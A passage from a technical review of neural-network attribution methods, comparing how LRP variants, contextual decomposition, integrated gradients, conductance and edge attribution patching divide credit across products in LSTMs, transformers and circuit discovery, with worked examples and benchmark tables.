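where sᵢ is the attention weight and Rᵢ is its relevance. In the example, the first raw score receives x₁(1.2 − 0.8 × 1.3) = 0.16x₁ and the second receives x₂(0.1 − 0.2 × 1.3) = −0.16x₂. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require raw scores that differ by ln 4, or about 1.39, so the two amounts add up to about 0.22. Only 0.22 of the 1.3 that entered the softmax continues to the query and key, where the method again splits it equally.

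Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 1.08 of relevance to a hidden bias. They argue that the softmax should have one because it returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. Because this bias absorbs relevance, an equal split at the product can still leave the value and whatever determined the weight with unequal shares. Here the values receive 1.3 of the 2.6, while the query and key together receive 0.22.

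AttnLRP doesn't use the equal split everywhere. At normalisation layers, it holds the divisor constant, as *XAI for Transformers* did. It expands around zero at these layers because an expansion around the actual input would lose more than 99% of the relevance to the constant term. At the softmax, it expands around the actual input.

MambaLRP also combines the rules. Mamba is a type of network that reads a sequence by repeatedly updating an internal state, with coefficients that depend on the current input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat these coefficients as constants, along with one factor of the activation function SiLU, which multiplies x by sigm(x). But when a Mamba block multiplies the result of the state update by a separate gate, they split the relevance equally between the two. They argue that this preserves the direction of the network's gradient, since halving a gradient changes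 only its length. Treating the gate as constant would remove the part of the gradient that runs through it. They reject treating the other factor as constant because it carries information from earlier tokens.

### Contextual decomposition

In 2018, James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu published contextual decomposition, a different way to handle LSTM products. The user picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every quantity in the network into a part due to that word or phrase and a part due to everything else.

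Suppose the gate is p₁ + r₁ and the signal is p₂ + r₂, where p is the phrase's part and r is the rest. Their product has four terms:

(p₁ + r₁)(p₂ + r₂) = p₁p₂ + p₁r₂ + r₁p₂ + r₁r₂

Leaving biases aside, the phrase keeps only p₁p₂ and both cross terms go to the rest, so the method doesn't split an interaction between the phrase and its context. In the running example, it gives 2 for a alone and 3 for b alone, the same as adding each input by itself. A phrase containing both inputs gets the full 9.

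To expand a product this way, contextual decomposition must first write each gate as a sum of parts, but a gate is a sigmoid of a sum. The method therefore assigns each term inside the activation function its Shapley value, with the terms as players and zero as the baseline. For tanh(2 − 1) = 0.76, the term 2 adds 0.96 if it comes first and 1.52 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 1.24. The term −1 receives −0.48. The method doesn't use Shapley values for the products between activation functions.

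### Tests on LSTMs

The 2019 study compared the four LRP rules with contextual decomposition and several other methods. It used LSTMs, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but one of its tests has a known correct answer.

In the first experiment, Arras and colleagues tested the rules on an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes of sentiment. They used 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each. For sentences that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured how fast accuracy fell. Signal-takes-all did about as well as contextual decomposition and as scoring each word by the effect of removing it alone. The equal split and both proportional rules did little better than deleting words at random.

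In the second experiment, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with one memory cell and 17 parameters, to add two numbers in a sequence. Each step supplied a pair of numbers, one of which was zero. The non-zero number was in the second position at the two steps to be added, and in the first position at all other steps. If a network has learned the sum, each of the two numbers should receive a score proportional to its value, and everything else should receive zero.

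| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal split | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.92% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.68% |

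When the task was to subtract the second number from the first, only signal-takes-all and gradient times input still gave correlations near 1 and −1, while contextual decomposition failed.

This experiment can show that a rule is wrong. The two numbers don't interact in a sum, so efficiency, dummy and additivity already determine their scores. A rule that sends relevance through the gates to unrelated steps therefore gives an incorrect answer. Gradient times input passes because it depends only on the function, which is linear here. The experiment can't show how to divide a real interaction, because the task doesn't contain one. An earlier version marked the relevant numbers with a separate input, so each number interacted with its marker. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

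Signal-takes-all did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, possibly because the network then used its gates to store the numbers.

The last experiment by Arras and colleagues included an interaction. In a simple game, an agent earns a reward for each coin it collects, but only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the total reward and traced the prediction back to the agent's actions. Picking up the moneybag opened the gate through which the network counted coins. Signal-takes-all gave the moneybag no relevance. The equal split and the proportional rule both gave it relevance, though a little remained inside the network.

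When three coins are collected after the moneybag, the reward is 3 and depends on both the moneybag and the coins. If the moneybag and each coin are players, the Shapley value gives 1.5 to the moneybag and 0.5 to each coin. Giving each coin 1 and the moneybag 0 also adds up to 3, but there would be no reward without the moneybag. The rule that did best in the word-removal and arithmetic tests therefore fails when the network stores something important in a gate.

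### Removal tests on newer networks

Later studies mostly use a version of the word-removal experiment. They replace parts of the input in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and plot the network's output after each step. They then measure the area between the two curves, which is large if removing high-scoring parts damages the prediction quickly and removing low-scoring parts barely affects it.

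In this test, Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the method from *XAI for Transformers*, which freezes the attention weights, on the language model LLaMa 2-7b. AttnLRP scored 2.50 against 1.72 on IMDB film reviews, and 10.93 against 7.85 when predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. In a separate test with annotated answers to questions, the highest-scoring token on Mixtral 8x7b lay within the answer 96% of the time for AttnLRP and 50% for the older method. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues link the larger gap on Mixtral to its additional layers, which also contain softmax functions and non-linear weighting. The two methods also treat the softmax differently, so the differences in score can't be credited to the equal split alone.

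You et al. repeated the comparison with the smaller model BERT and, as a second test, measured the correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores. They used short film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
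| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, frozen weights agree with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the better removal score. On IMDB, the two rules' correlations with leave-one-out are nearly equal, and frozen weights have the better removal score, whereas Achtibat and colleagues found the reverse for LLaMa 2. The correlation test treats leave-one-out as the correct answer, but leave-one-out has the worst removal score of the three methods.

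You et al. attribute much of the difference on SST to AttnLRP's softmax rule. When several raw scores are large but similar, the effect of small changes to one of them is weak evidence of what happens when a token is removed entirely. Freezing the weights in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. These results are useful for someone who wants a fast approximation to leave-one-out, but they can't establish how to divide a product, because leave-one-out with a zero baseline gives the full product to every factor.

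Removal scores have a different limitation, since they depend only on how a method ranks the inputs. In the running example, the equal split gives 4 to a and 5 to b. Signal-takes-all, with b as the signal, gives 2 and 7, and uncorrected gradient times input gives 6 and 7. All three methods rank b above a, so they get the same removal score.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the product rule, because they changed only how MambaLRP treats one gate. They tested this change on SST-2, a two-class version of SST, and on photographs from ImageNet.

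| Treatment of the gate in MambaLRP | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No correction, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate treated as a constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

The equal split did best on both. Treating the gate as a constant, which conserves relevance, did worse than leaving the doubling in place, so conserving relevance evidently doesn't by itself improve the removal score. In the same network, however, treating the coefficients of the state update as constants greatly improved the ranking. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stopped doing so, the scores fell to 0.577 and 0.144.

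### Finding the subject of a verb

In 2025, Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to build a test with a known answer for real language models. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". They collected more than 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. For each sentence, they explained the difference between the model's logits for the singular and plural verb forms. A good explanation should point to the subject.

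They compared AttnLRP with a version of LRP that freezes the attention weights, and with ALTI-Logit, which also freezes them but doesn't trace credit back through the MLP layers. They didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | LRP, frozen weights | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
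|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.080 |
| GPT2-small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP does better than frozen weights on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Llama's gated MLP layers do not seem to explain the difference, since BERT and GPT-2 both lack them but have opposite results.

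The product rule may not be the main cause of the differences between methods. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit and LRP differ by 0.129 although both freeze the attention weights, while LRP and AttnLRP differ by only 0.033. On BERT-base, gradient magnitude identifies the subject as often as AttnLRP does (0.775), although it doesn't divide up the output.

The results also depend on which subject is counted as the correct answer. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT2-small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark, using a measure based on the subject's rank. Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with the right subjects. They also tried a measure based on the assumption that every token outside the subject should score zero or less. All the decomposition methods did worse than random scores on it, and Arras and colleagues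 concluded that the assumption was wrong.

Even with correct labels, grammar determines only which word should matter to the verb, not how much of the logit difference belongs to the subject's value vector and how much to the attention weight that selected it. Part of the credit for that weight flows back through the key to the subject, and part through the query to the token where the model makes its prediction. Several different divisions can therefore give the subject the highest score. A method that consistently misses the subject is a poor guide to what the model used, but methods that find it may still divide the product differently.

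## Should credit depend on how the network computes its function?

A rule that passes credit back through a network step by step can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Testing only one of the networks can't reveal this. The axiom of implementation invariance rules it out by requiring that networks computing the same function receive the same scores.

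### The argument from 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the axiom from the purpose of attribution, which is to assign credit for an output to the inputs. That purpose makes no reference to how the network works inside. They also point out that when a network has more parameters than its function needs, training can produce the same function with different parameter values, depending for instance on where it started. If the scores changed with those values, they would reflect an unimportant detail of training.

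The Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG) satisfy the axiom because they use only the function's outputs or its gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP and DeepLIFT violate it. Like LRP, DeepLIFT works backward from the output. It compares each neuron's value on the actual input with its value on the baseline, and uses ratios of these changes instead of gradients.

For gradients, the chain rule guarantees the same result whether we differentiate the whole function at once or go through its intermediate quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that ratios of finite changes don't obey this rule. The formula they print to show it has only one intermediate quantity, and in that case the ratios do multiply correctly, because the middle change cancels. The failure needs several quantities that combine, as in the two networks of their example:

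f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For non-negative inputs, both networks return x₁ − 1 − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, constant receives nothing | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
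| LRP, constant receives its share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, an inner ReLU has already removed the first unit of x₁, so the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and −1 unchanged.

Whether LRP violates the axiom depends on the version. If the constant −1 receives its share of the relevance, LRP gives the two networks the same scores, because it then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function. The version that divides all the relevance among the inputs violates the axiom. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) accept that DeepLIFT, which two of them had helped to develop, violates it too. They explain that DeepLIFT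 uses the network's internal structure and so can give slightly different results for equivalent networks.

### Three factors in two groupings

Even the simplest rule has this problem with products. If a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the product abc is 24. A network can compute it by multiplying a by b first and then by c, or by multiplying b by c first and then by a. Suppose the equal-split rule divides the credit at each multiplication.

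| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (ab)c | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as a(bc) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value or IG on the whole function | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If each multiplication splits its credit equally between its two inputs, then in (ab)c, c receives 1/2 of the credit and a and b receive 1/4 each. In a(bc), a receives 1/2 and b and c receive 1/4 each. The differences grow with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten factors from left to right, the last receives 1/2 of the credit and the first two receive 1/512 each, whereas the Shapley value gives every factor 1/10.

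AttnLRP's uniform rule would give a, b and c a third of the credit each if the software treated abc as one three-way product. Whether it does so can depend on the program. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a form of LRP that follows the graph of executed operations that PyTorch, TensorFlow and similar frameworks record for computing gradients. Ordinary code computes abc as two multiplications whose order depends on the brackets, so an equal split on such a graph would also depend on the brackets.

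The order of multiplication also varies in practice. Some transformers leave out the softmax, so an attention head's output is a sum of products of a query, a key and a value. Multiplying keys by values first gives the same output as multiplying queries by keys first, but takes less computation on long texts. Under the equal split, the query receives half of the credit if keys and values are multiplied first, and a quarter if queries and keys are.

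### Integrating at each step, or along the inputs' path

IG avoids the problem only if we apply it to the whole function. Let u = ab = 6 be the intermediate product. If we apply IG to the last multiplication, moving u and c in a straight line from zero, each receives 12. Applying IG to ab then splits u's 12 equally between a and b. So a, b and c receive 6, 6 and 12, the same as with the equal split.

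The Shapley value behaves the same way when we compute it separately for each step. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes DeepSHAP, which passes approximate Shapley values back through a chain of models. In one example, a bank's loan model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. The bank divides the credit for its decision among its own data and the two scores, and each company divides its score's share among the data it used. Nobody has to reveal a model, and the final attributions add up to the change in the bank's output.

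But the credits can depend on which company does which calculation. Suppose the loan score is abc, the credit company computes ab, and the bank multiplies by c. With exact Shapley values at each step, a, b and c receive 6, 6 and 12. If the credit company supplied only a and the bank multiplied all three numbers, each would receive 8, although neither the data nor the loan score had changed. Chen and colleagues concede that DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running to completion a method that satisfies the axioms or using models people can interpret directly. The first option requires access to every model in the chain, which companies may refuse to give.

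With access to the whole network, we can score intermediate quantities without this fault by using conductance, which moves only the inputs in a straight line and lets the hidden units follow. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit y as

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dt

The first derivative is the rate at which the output changes with the hidden unit, and the second is the rate at which the hidden unit changes with input i. For u = ab, the output changes with u at the rate c, which is 4t partway along the line. So

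credit through u from a = 2 ∫₀¹ (4t)(3t) dt = 8

credit through u from b = 3 ∫₀¹ (4t)(2t) dt = 8

credit to c = 4 ∫₀¹ (2t)(3t) dt = 8

The intermediate product u therefore receives 16, two thirds of the output, and passes 8 to each of its factors. Applying IG separately to the last step gave u only 12 because that calculation increases u and c in proportion. When the inputs grow in proportion instead, c equals 4t but u equals 6t², so u lags behind c and receives more of the credit.

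Shrikumar and colleagues prove that this holds for any hidden layer. Adding up (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂y/∂xᵢ over the inputs gives the rate at which the hidden unit y changes along the path. Conductance is therefore a path method applied to the hidden layer, on the curve that the hidden values trace as the inputs move. This form is also easier to compute. The program multiplies the output's gradient at the hidden unit by the change in that unit at each small step, then sums the products. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find important neurons in a cross-encoder, a model for information retrieval.

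Dhamdhere and colleagues call conductance a mathematically natural score for hidden units and support it with experiments, but they do not prove that it is the only acceptable one. In an image classifier with 5,484 filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern), they removed the filters with the highest conductance until the prediction changed. Over 100 images, they had to remove 3.7 filters on average.

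Shrikumar and colleagues instead tested how well scores predict the effect of resetting neurons to their baseline values in a classifier of handwritten digits. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than conductance's in one layer and 43% lower in the next. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, while conductance with ten integration steps took 564. DeepLIFT's lower error came mostly from a special rule for certain layers, since without that rule the two methods had nearly the same error. Breaking implementation invariance evidently didn't make DeepLIFT worse at this task. But the experiment used only one implementation of the classifier, so it didn't measure how much the scores would change if someone rewrote the network without changing its function.

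### Local rules that survive regrouping

Conductance is slower than LRP because it has to run the network at many points along the path. We would like a local rule for products that gives the same scores however we group the factors. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out which rules can do this.

They consider two factors a and b, both greater than 1, and a rule whose shares depend only on these two values. The rule must conserve relevance, vary continuously with the factors and treat them symmetrically, so that swapping their values swaps their shares. If all ways of placing the brackets in a longer product must give the same scores, only one rule remains:

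share of a = log a / (log a + log b)

The proof begins with a product of N equal factors. For any two neighbours, we can place the brackets so that the network multiplies those two first, and symmetry then gives them equal credit. Because credit must not depend on where the brackets are, every pair of neighbours receives equal credit in any grouping, so each factor receives 1/N of the total.

The product 2 × 8 can be written as 2 × (2 × 2 × 2). Each of the four 2s receives a quarter of the output, 16, so the 8 must receive three quarters. A local rule depends only on the values 2 and 8, so it must give them 4 and 12 even if the 8 didn't come from a product. These shares are proportional to the logarithms, since log 8 is three times log 2. The same argument applies whenever one logarithm is a rational multiple of the other, and continuity extends the result to the remaining cases.

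For the factors 2, 3 and 4, the rule gives about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5 of the product, 24, whether the network computes (ab)c or a(bc). Equal thirds don't depend on the grouping either, but a local rule can't produce them. To give c a third of (ab)c, the rule would need information that the 6 is a product of two factors, and a local rule receives only the number.

We can also get the logarithmic shares by integrating gradients along a path where each factor goes from 1 to its final value as a power, so that a passes through aᵗ and b through bᵗ. This divides the change from 1 to abc in proportion to the factors' logarithms. The product of a and b passes through (ab)ᵗ, a path of the same kind, so the rule holds whether we treat ab as one factor or two. Straight lines from zero don't multiply to give another straight line, as the curve 6t² showed. The logarithmic rule measures each factor from 1,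 the value at which it would leave the product unchanged.

The theorem does not cover most products in a network, because attention weights and sigmoid gates lie between 0 and 1, and values are often negative. A negative number has no real logarithm, and when two positive factors multiply to 1, the formula divides by zero. If we apply it anyway to the attention weight of 0.8 and the value of 3, the weight receives −0.61 of the 2.4 and the value receives 3.01. Such a rule would give negative credit even to the weight on the token that the head attends to most, though the negative score could be read as a penalty for shrinking the value.

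Logarithms had appeared in LRP before, for another reason. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trace a delayed reward back to the actions that earned it. For products of two positive factors, their appendix lists an equal split, a split based on deep Taylor decomposition and one that uses natural logarithms. They justify the logarithms by saturation, meaning that a factor can only move between a minimum and a maximum. That argument doesn't address regrouping. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) cites *RUDDER* as the source of the equal-split rule.

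The choice matters less in RUDDER than in an explanation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a reward over the sequence of actions leaves the best strategy unchanged, provided the total stays the same, though a poor split may slow learning. They prefer not to use LRP or IG for this, and instead credit each action with the change in the predicted total reward when it occurs.

### Giving everything to the signal

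In their own networks, Xiong and colleagues drop symmetry and give all the credit to the signal instead of using the logarithmic rule. Their hyperbolic neural networks represent data as points in a curved space, which suits tree-like data because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Two common coordinate systems, the Poincaré ball and the Lorentz hyperboloid, describe the same space, so researchers can convert a network from one to the other without changing its function. Xiong and colleagues require the scores to stay the same too, which is implementation invariance restricted to this kind of conversion.

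The step in question multiplies a vector of coordinates by a single number that depends on the vector's length. This takes one multiplication in Poincaré coordinates and two when going through Lorentz coordinates. At each multiplication, this version of the half rule leaves half of each coordinate's relevance with that coordinate and assigns the other half to the multiplier. Because the multiplier depends on the length, its half returns to the coordinates in proportion to their squares. Half of the relevance therefore stays in place after one multiplication, but only a quarter after two.

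In their numerical test, the coordinates are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and the output is the first coordinate after scaling, 0.210.

| Rule | Computation | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Direct | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.008 |
| Half | Through Lorentz coordinates | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| All to signal | Either | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |

Under the half rule, even the ranking of the inputs differs between the two computations. The first input scores highest in the direct computation, and the second scores highest in the other.

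Xiong and colleagues also consider rules that leave some other fixed fraction of the relevance in place. If the fraction is η, then η² remains after two multiplications, so only η = 0 and η = 1 give the same scores for one multiplication and two. To choose between them, they let the curvature of the space go to zero. The step then does nothing, apart from multiplying by a constant in Lorentz coordinates, and they require the rule to leave the relevance where it is. This requirement selects η = 1, the signal-takes-all rule, but only among rules that leave a fixed fraction in place.

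Regrouping the factors doesn't change the scores under the signal-takes-all rule, because every multiplier receives zero, however many there are. But someone still has to say which factor is the signal. If one network treats a as the gate in ab and an equivalent network treats b as the gate, a receives 0 and b receives ab in the first network, and the scores are swapped in the second. The rule is therefore invariant only across implementations that agree on the signal. It also has the weakness that Arras and colleagues found with the moneybag, which received no credit because the network had stored it in a gate.

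Xiong and colleagues compared the rules on classifiers for three datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs. sEEG contains recordings from electrodes inside the brains of nine people, and the network predicts whether their working memory is under high or low load. The removal score measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when the parts of the input that received the most credit are removed, so higher is better. The retention score measures the fall when only those parts remain, so lower is better. Both scores are averages over different amounts of removal.

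| Method | MNIST removal | MNIST retention | sEEG removal | sEEG retention | CIFAR-10 removal | CIFAR-10 retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to signal | 0.670 | −0.003 | 0.313 | −0.111 | 0.637 | 0.277 |
| Half | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.310 | −0.106 | 0.588 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.664 | 0.000 | 0.309 | −0.113 | 0.683 | 0.495 |
| Random ranking | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.664 | 0.663 |

All-to-signal clearly beats the half rule on MNIST. On sEEG the two removal scores differ by 0.003, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each, so the difference is too small to show which rule is better. On CIFAR-10 all-to-signal beats the half rule on both measures and has the best retention score of any method tested. But its removal score is below that of a random ranking, which means that removing the pixels it ranks highest harms the prediction less than removing pixels at random. A possible reason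 is that random removal scatters blank pixels across the image, which may disrupt the prediction more than a blank region does.

IG, which fully satisfies implementation invariance, does about as well on MNIST as all-to-signal, a local rule. IG takes 42 milliseconds per image and all-to-signal takes 0.5, so the local rule's main advantage there is speed.

### Same function, different mechanism

Someone who studies mechanisms may find the axiom odd. They want to know how a network gets from input to output, and a method that gives (ab)c and a(bc) identical scores seems to discard that information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the logic the network uses.

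The conflict is limited because the axiom covers only networks that agree on every possible input, including unnatural ones. Separately trained networks rarely agree that completely, so IG can give them different scores even if they agree on all realistic inputs. Similarly, if the only realistic values of a and b are 0 and 1, 4ab and 4a²b³ are equal on every realistic input, but IG scores them differently. In practice, the axiom mostly applies to different ways of writing the same network.

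The equal split's scores change with the order of multiplication, but a reader can't infer the order from them. Scores of 6, 6 and 12 could mean that c was multiplied last or that c matters twice as much as a. Changing a, b or c also has the same effect on the output whichever order the network uses, so no experiment on the inputs could confirm that c deserves 12 under one order and 6 under another.

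The networks differ in their intermediate quantities, and scores for those quantities can reflect the difference. Under conductance, the unit ab scores 16 in the network that computes (ab)c, and the unit bc scores 16 in the network that computes a(bc). All three inputs receive 8 in both networks. A defender of the axiom could therefore reply that a researcher first chooses which quantities inside the network, called nodes, will receive scores, and that the axiom then applies only to the function between those nodes and the output. The choice of nodes brings in information about the mechanism, and the scores needn't depend on how the software carries out the steps between the nodes and the output.

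The result of Shrikumar and colleagues fits this reply, since it treats a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. The hidden layer's scores stay the same if someone rewrites the later layers without changing their function, or rewrites the earlier layers without changing how the hidden units respond to the inputs.

Even with the nodes fixed, the axiom doesn't determine the scores. For the nodes ab and c, IG on a straight line gives 12 and 12, while conductance gives 16 and 8. Neither pair of scores depends on how the network carries out the last multiplication. Straight-line IG treats ab as a quantity that can change independently of a and b, as when a researcher overwrites it directly. Conductance measures how much of the change passes through ab as the inputs grow together. A researcher has to know which of these the explanation is meant to describe.

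The reply also weakens as the nodes get closer together. If every operation is a node, the function between neighbouring nodes is a single sum or product, which leaves nothing to rewrite. The equal split then satisfies implementation invariance at every step but not for the whole network, because it still gives the inputs either 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on how the network computes the function.

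Much therefore depends on choosing nodes that correspond to real parts of the mechanism. The conversion to Lorentz coordinates adds a multiplication that changes only the notation, and the half rule wrongly credits that multiplication. The order of multiplication in abc can be just as trivial if one line of code multiplies the three numbers. But if an early layer writes ab into the residual stream and a much later layer multiplies it by c, the layers in between can read ab, and a researcher can overwrite it and see what changes. The function is abc in both cases, so a researcher can't use implementation invariance to decide whether ab should be a node.

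## How are these methods used to find circuits?

A researcher looking for a circuit chooses the nodes, usually attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons, before computing any scores. Edges are the connections between nodes. Most circuit methods start from activation patching, in which the researcher replaces a node's clean activation n with its value n′ on a contrasting prompt. The node's score is the resulting fall in L, a measure of the behaviour, which is usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

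Patching is leave-one-out with the contrasting prompt as the baseline, so it double-counts joint effects. In the attention product that rose from 0.2 to 2.4, restoring the old weight lowers the output by 1.8, and restoring the old value lowers it by 1.6. These effects sum to 3.4, although the output changed by only 2.2.

### From patching to gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each node's change by the gradient on the clean prompt:

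(n − n′) · ∂L/∂n

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of nodes, as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues explain in *RelP* (2025). The estimate is exact for one factor of a product. The gradient with respect to the attention weight is the value, 3, so the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Attribution patching's estimate fails where the output levels off. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the difference between their raw scores rises from 0 on the contrasting prompt to 6 on the clean one. The softmax raises the first token's weight from 0.5 to 0.998. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of 0.015 instead of 0.498. Averaging the gradient over points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients (IG) does, recovers the real change.

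### From edge scores to a circuit

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to edges. A component's input is the sum of earlier outputs, so the change in that input is the sum of the changes in those outputs. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in the earlier output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over several points between the contrasting and the clean prompt.

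Seth and colleagues describe a version of EAP-IG that moves the receiving component's input in a straight line. If everything else stays at its clean value, the scores of the edges into that component add up to the effect of patching its whole input. Scores over the whole graph don't add up to a total effect in this way, because an effect that passes through three components in a row appears in the scores at each of them.

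The simplest way to get a circuit is to rank the edges by the size of their scores and keep the top k. The researcher then replaces the activations outside the circuit and computes its faithfulness:

[L(circuit) − L(nothing kept)] / [L(whole model) − L(nothing kept)]

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on this measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models, part of which compares circuit-finding methods. It computes faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and the full model's performance, so a low CMD is better. Attribution-based methods and methods that train a mask over the edges did best.

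The way edges are selected also affects these results. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) resample the data to find edges with consistent scores, favour strongly positive edges, and replace greedy selection with integer linear programming, which chooses the edges together. They obtained more faithful circuits on several of the benchmark's tasks and models. Two attribution methods therefore have to be compared using the same selection procedure.

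Ranking edges one at a time can also miss components that work together. In the indirect object identification task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Name Mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads stop them from copying the repeated name. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that edge attribution patching (EAP) gives S-Inhibition heads low scores in GPT-2 Small and drops some of them when it keeps only about 6% of the edges.

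The table compares EAP with edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, and with a hybrid that uses EAP to select a generous set of edges and then applies edge pruning to them. Accuracy is measured as agreement with a circuit that researchers had found by hand.

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 1,579 seconds |

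The hybrid method kept the S-Inhibition heads. Gu and colleagues argue that EAP misses interactions because it uses a linear approximation. An unfavourable split of a product between its factors is probably not the cause, because a plain gradient gives each factor the full joint effect.

### Four versions of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients was designed for a network's inputs, and circuit researchers have adapted it to internal nodes in several ways. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare these adaptations and warn that they may not satisfy the original axioms. The researchers consider conductance, which tracks the hidden units as the inputs change, arguably the most principled version, but recent benchmarks do not use it.

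IG-inputs also moves the inputs. It multiplies the average gradient at each node by the node's total change, which matches conductance only if the node changes at a steady rate. IG-activations moves each node's value directly. Its formula moves one node while the others keep their clean values, though a program can also move several nodes together.

The product abc, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, shows how much the versions can differ. With ab and c as the nodes and zero as the baseline, the output to explain is 24.

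| Version | Credit to ab | Credit to c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| IG-inputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| IG-activations, nodes moved together | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| IG-activations, one node at a time | 24 | 24 | 48 |

IG-inputs loses 4 because ab grows as 6t² when the inputs grow in proportion. Most of that growth comes late, when the gradient is large, and a plain average gives those steps too little weight. Moving one node at a time gives leave-one-out scores again because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral for a single node equals the effect of patching it. This version therefore estimates activation patching accurately but doesn't divide the interaction. So knowing that a paper uses integrated gradients isn't enough to tell whether its scores satisfy efficiency.

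### An axiom about coordinates
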